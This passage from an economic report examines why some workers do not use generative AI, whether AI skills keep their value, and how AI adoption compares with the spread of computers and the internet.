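| Frequently | 7% | 16% | 77% |

A quarter of non-users had started by the next survey, so many of them were evidently not shut out, but people also stop. If everyone kept moving between the groups at these rates, the share who rarely or never use AI would settle at about 31%, down from roughly half in early 2026. This estimate is rough because the surveys were a year apart at first and three months apart later, and because the people who still haven't started may be the hardest to persuade.

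Most of the recent growth in frequent use has come from occasional users. The share of people using AI occasionally has been roughly flat since spring 2025, and Makridis concludes that few new people were starting to use it. But Bick and colleagues found that the average time users spent with generative AI at work had been flat since late 2024. People may be using AI more often but in shorter sessions, or the two surveys may differ because Gallup asks about all kinds of AI, not just generative AI.

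### Why people don't use AI

The simplest reason some workers don't use AI is that it can't help with their job. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, nobody used it for driving trucks or preparing patient treatment areas. Roughly 60% of workers told the New York Fed that AI training wasn't important to them, and almost half of that group said they didn't expect to use AI in their job. This will change only if the technology or the job does. It also matters less to the gap between workers who adapt and those who don't, because a truck driver doesn't fall behind other drivers by not using AI.

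Employers are a second obstacle. In November 2025, 37% of workers told the New York Fed that their workplace didn't offer AI tools, and another 11% said it prohibited them. This is changing slowly. Kemp reports that 41% of employees said in February 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI, up three points in a quarter. At that pace, it would take more than three years to reach 80%.

Imas argues in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that access to AI tools leads to benefits when employers also provide training, time to experiment and managers' support. Makridis reports that workers who thought their employer had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than otherwise similar workers, although keen users may also be more likely to notice a strategy. In 2024, 15% of US employees strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy, and the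 share has since risen to 26%.

Lack of training should be easier to fix. Danes who didn't use AI most often said it was because they needed training, according to research that Henseke cites. Women gave this reason more often than men, so training might narrow the gender gap. Men more often cited their employer's restrictions. But many people don't seem to feel they're missing much. When the New York Fed asked workers without AI training how much pay they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered it, 61% said they wouldn't give up any. The average was 11% of salary because a minority would give up a lot.

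The effort of learning can also put people off. About 19% of the AI users in that survey said tasks took longer because they were still learning. In Korea, 36% of users told Suh and Oh that their output had fallen, and 40% of these said they weren't yet used to the tools. Practice should solve this for people who persist, but some will give up first.

Some people have tried AI and don't trust it. Biz New Orleans' *Why Some Workers are Embracing AI While Others Won’t Use It* describes a lawyer who tested it for legal research and found that it made things up. Better models should make such experiences rarer, but people caught in the "belief trap" won't notice the improvement.

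Other workers don't want to use AI. Among workers who had AI at their company but didn't use it, 46% told Gallup that they preferred to keep working as they did, and about four in ten were ethically opposed to it. The preference for familiar methods may weaken as colleagues and software change, but ethical objections probably won't fade just because the technology gets better. If AI skill comes to affect pay, these workers may earn less because they refuse to use AI, and giving them access or training wouldn't help.

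### Equal use and unequal benefits

Getting everyone to use AI would close much of the gap in benefits. Lazer and colleagues found that 59% of workers with a graduate degree said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high-school graduates. Among people who used AI at least monthly, the shares were about 80% and 67%. If high-school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees and their 67% rate held, about 49% of them would save an hour or more, which would close three-quarters of the 39-point gap.

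The calculation optimistically assumes that AI would suit non-users' jobs as well as it suits the jobs of similar people who already use it. An hour is also a low threshold. The 9% of workers who said that AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Some of them may be much more skilled with AI than other workers, but some probably just have jobs that suit it unusually well.

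Training might help spread these benefits. Among AI users, 83% of those with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. But employers may offer training mainly in jobs where AI is most useful, so the difference isn't necessarily due to the training.

### How long AI skill keeps its value

A head start in skill can disappear because latecomers learn or because the skill goes out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of regular use adds 10 points of AI skill, and that a fixed share *d* of everyone's existing skill becomes useless each year. If an early user and a late starter both keep practising, the part of the early user's lead that remains after *t* years is

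(1 − d)^t,

and nobody's skill can rise above 10/*d* points.

| Share of skill that dates each year | Lead left after three years | Most skill a regular user can have |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 100 points |
| 30% | 34% | 33 points |
| 50% | 13% | 20 points |

So rapid change in the tools helps people who start late, because it erases old leads and limits how far regular users can get ahead of people who have never used AI. But it hurts anyone who learns the tools once and then stops. If half of AI skill goes out of date every year, a person who took a course in 2023 and never practised again would have about an eighth of that skill left in 2026.

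Some AI skills become outdated quickly. Popular advice in 2023 was to tell the model to think step by step. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested this instruction on several models. It generally improved the average performance of older kinds of model slightly, but it added little to models that already reason before answering, and it made them slower. A worker who had memorised such tricks would have lost most of the benefit within about two years.

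Better models don't make all instruction less valuable, though. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned 1,893 people to different versions of the image generator DALL-E without telling them which one. Each person had ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it. People with the newer DALL-E 3 got closer than people with DALL-E 2. About half of the improvement came from the better model, and the other half came from people writing longer, more descriptive prompts. When software rewrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, more than half of its advantage over DALL-E 2 disappeared.

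The better model therefore gave people more reason to describe what they wanted in detail. But they worked this out within ten attempts and without training, so this kind of skill may be valuable without being scarce. The experiment used image generators that are now old. Participants could also see at once how close they had come, whereas someone who asks an agent for a market forecast may wait months to find out whether it was accurate.

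Agents make cleverly worded prompts less important, but they require people to decide what to hand over, set a clear goal, and judge a large amount of finished work. These skills may stay useful for longer because they depend on knowing what good work looks like rather than on one model's quirks. Many people also learned them by managing others before AI existed. Kemp reports that among employees who use AI, 21% of leaders said it had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees who manage nobody. Leaders also have different tasks, so skill at delegating may not explain the difference. If it does, a manager who starts using agents this year could soon overtake a junior colleague who has used chatbots since 2022.

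How fast new users catch up probably depends on the tool. In the customer support study, workers who got the assistant several months late improved much as earlier users had. Anthropic's longer-standing users were only about four points more successful than newer ones doing similar tasks. Both results suggest that a late starter can get most of the benefit of chat tools within months. No equivalent study seems to have followed the same people using AI agents from their first week until they stopped improving.

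### Computers and the internet

Earlier technologies have had time to spread much further than generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that early use of generative AI at work resembled early use of personal computers, with similar differences by education and occupation. But AI has spread faster, reaching about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took, according to Harvard University.

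The table shows two stages in the spread of these technologies among Americans. The computer figures come from Krueger's 1993 study of pay, and the internet figures come from *Americans' Internet Access* (2015), by Perrin and Duggan of the Pew Research Center.

| Technology | Year | High school only | College degree | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer at work | 1984 | 19% | 42% | 22 | 2.2 |
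| Computer at work | 1989 | 29% | 58% | 29 | 2.0 |
| Internet, anywhere | 2000 | 40% | 78% | 38 | 2.0 |
| Internet, anywhere | 2015 | 76% | 95% | 19 | 1.3 |

In the 1980s, the gap in computer use grew in percentage points while the ratio between the groups fell slightly, as with AI today. Such a gap can narrow later, once most of the early group has the technology and the others catch up. This happened with internet use, but the gap took 15 years to halve. The internet figures also include use at home, which depends less on a person's job. In 2003, only 56% of workers used a computer at work, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

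Pay inequality still grew over much of the period when computers and the internet were spreading to less educated people. In a 2014 article on education and earnings, Autor compared American men who worked full-time, year-round. After inflation, the typical college graduate earned about $17,000 a year more than the typical high-school graduate in 1979 and $35,000 more in 2012.

Computers changed the demand for whole occupations, as Autor's history of work describes, so pay gaps could widen even between workers who used computers equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer earning $80,000 and a clerk earning $40,000 get computers on the same day. The engineer can now test ten designs in the time it took to test one, firms want more engineers, and the engineer's pay rises to $100,000. The clerk's computer does much of the filing, firms need fewer clerks, and the clerk's pay falls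 to $38,000. Both use computers, but the engineer now earns 2.6 times as much as the clerk, up from twice as much.

Computers were not the only influence on pay in these decades. Others included the slower growth in education that Goldin and Katz describe. But there is other evidence that leading in computer use did not guarantee job security. Krueger found that 43% of American women used a computer at work in 1989, compared with 32% of men. Many of the heaviest users were clerical workers, and computers later reduced the number of jobs for some clerical workers, including accounting clerks.
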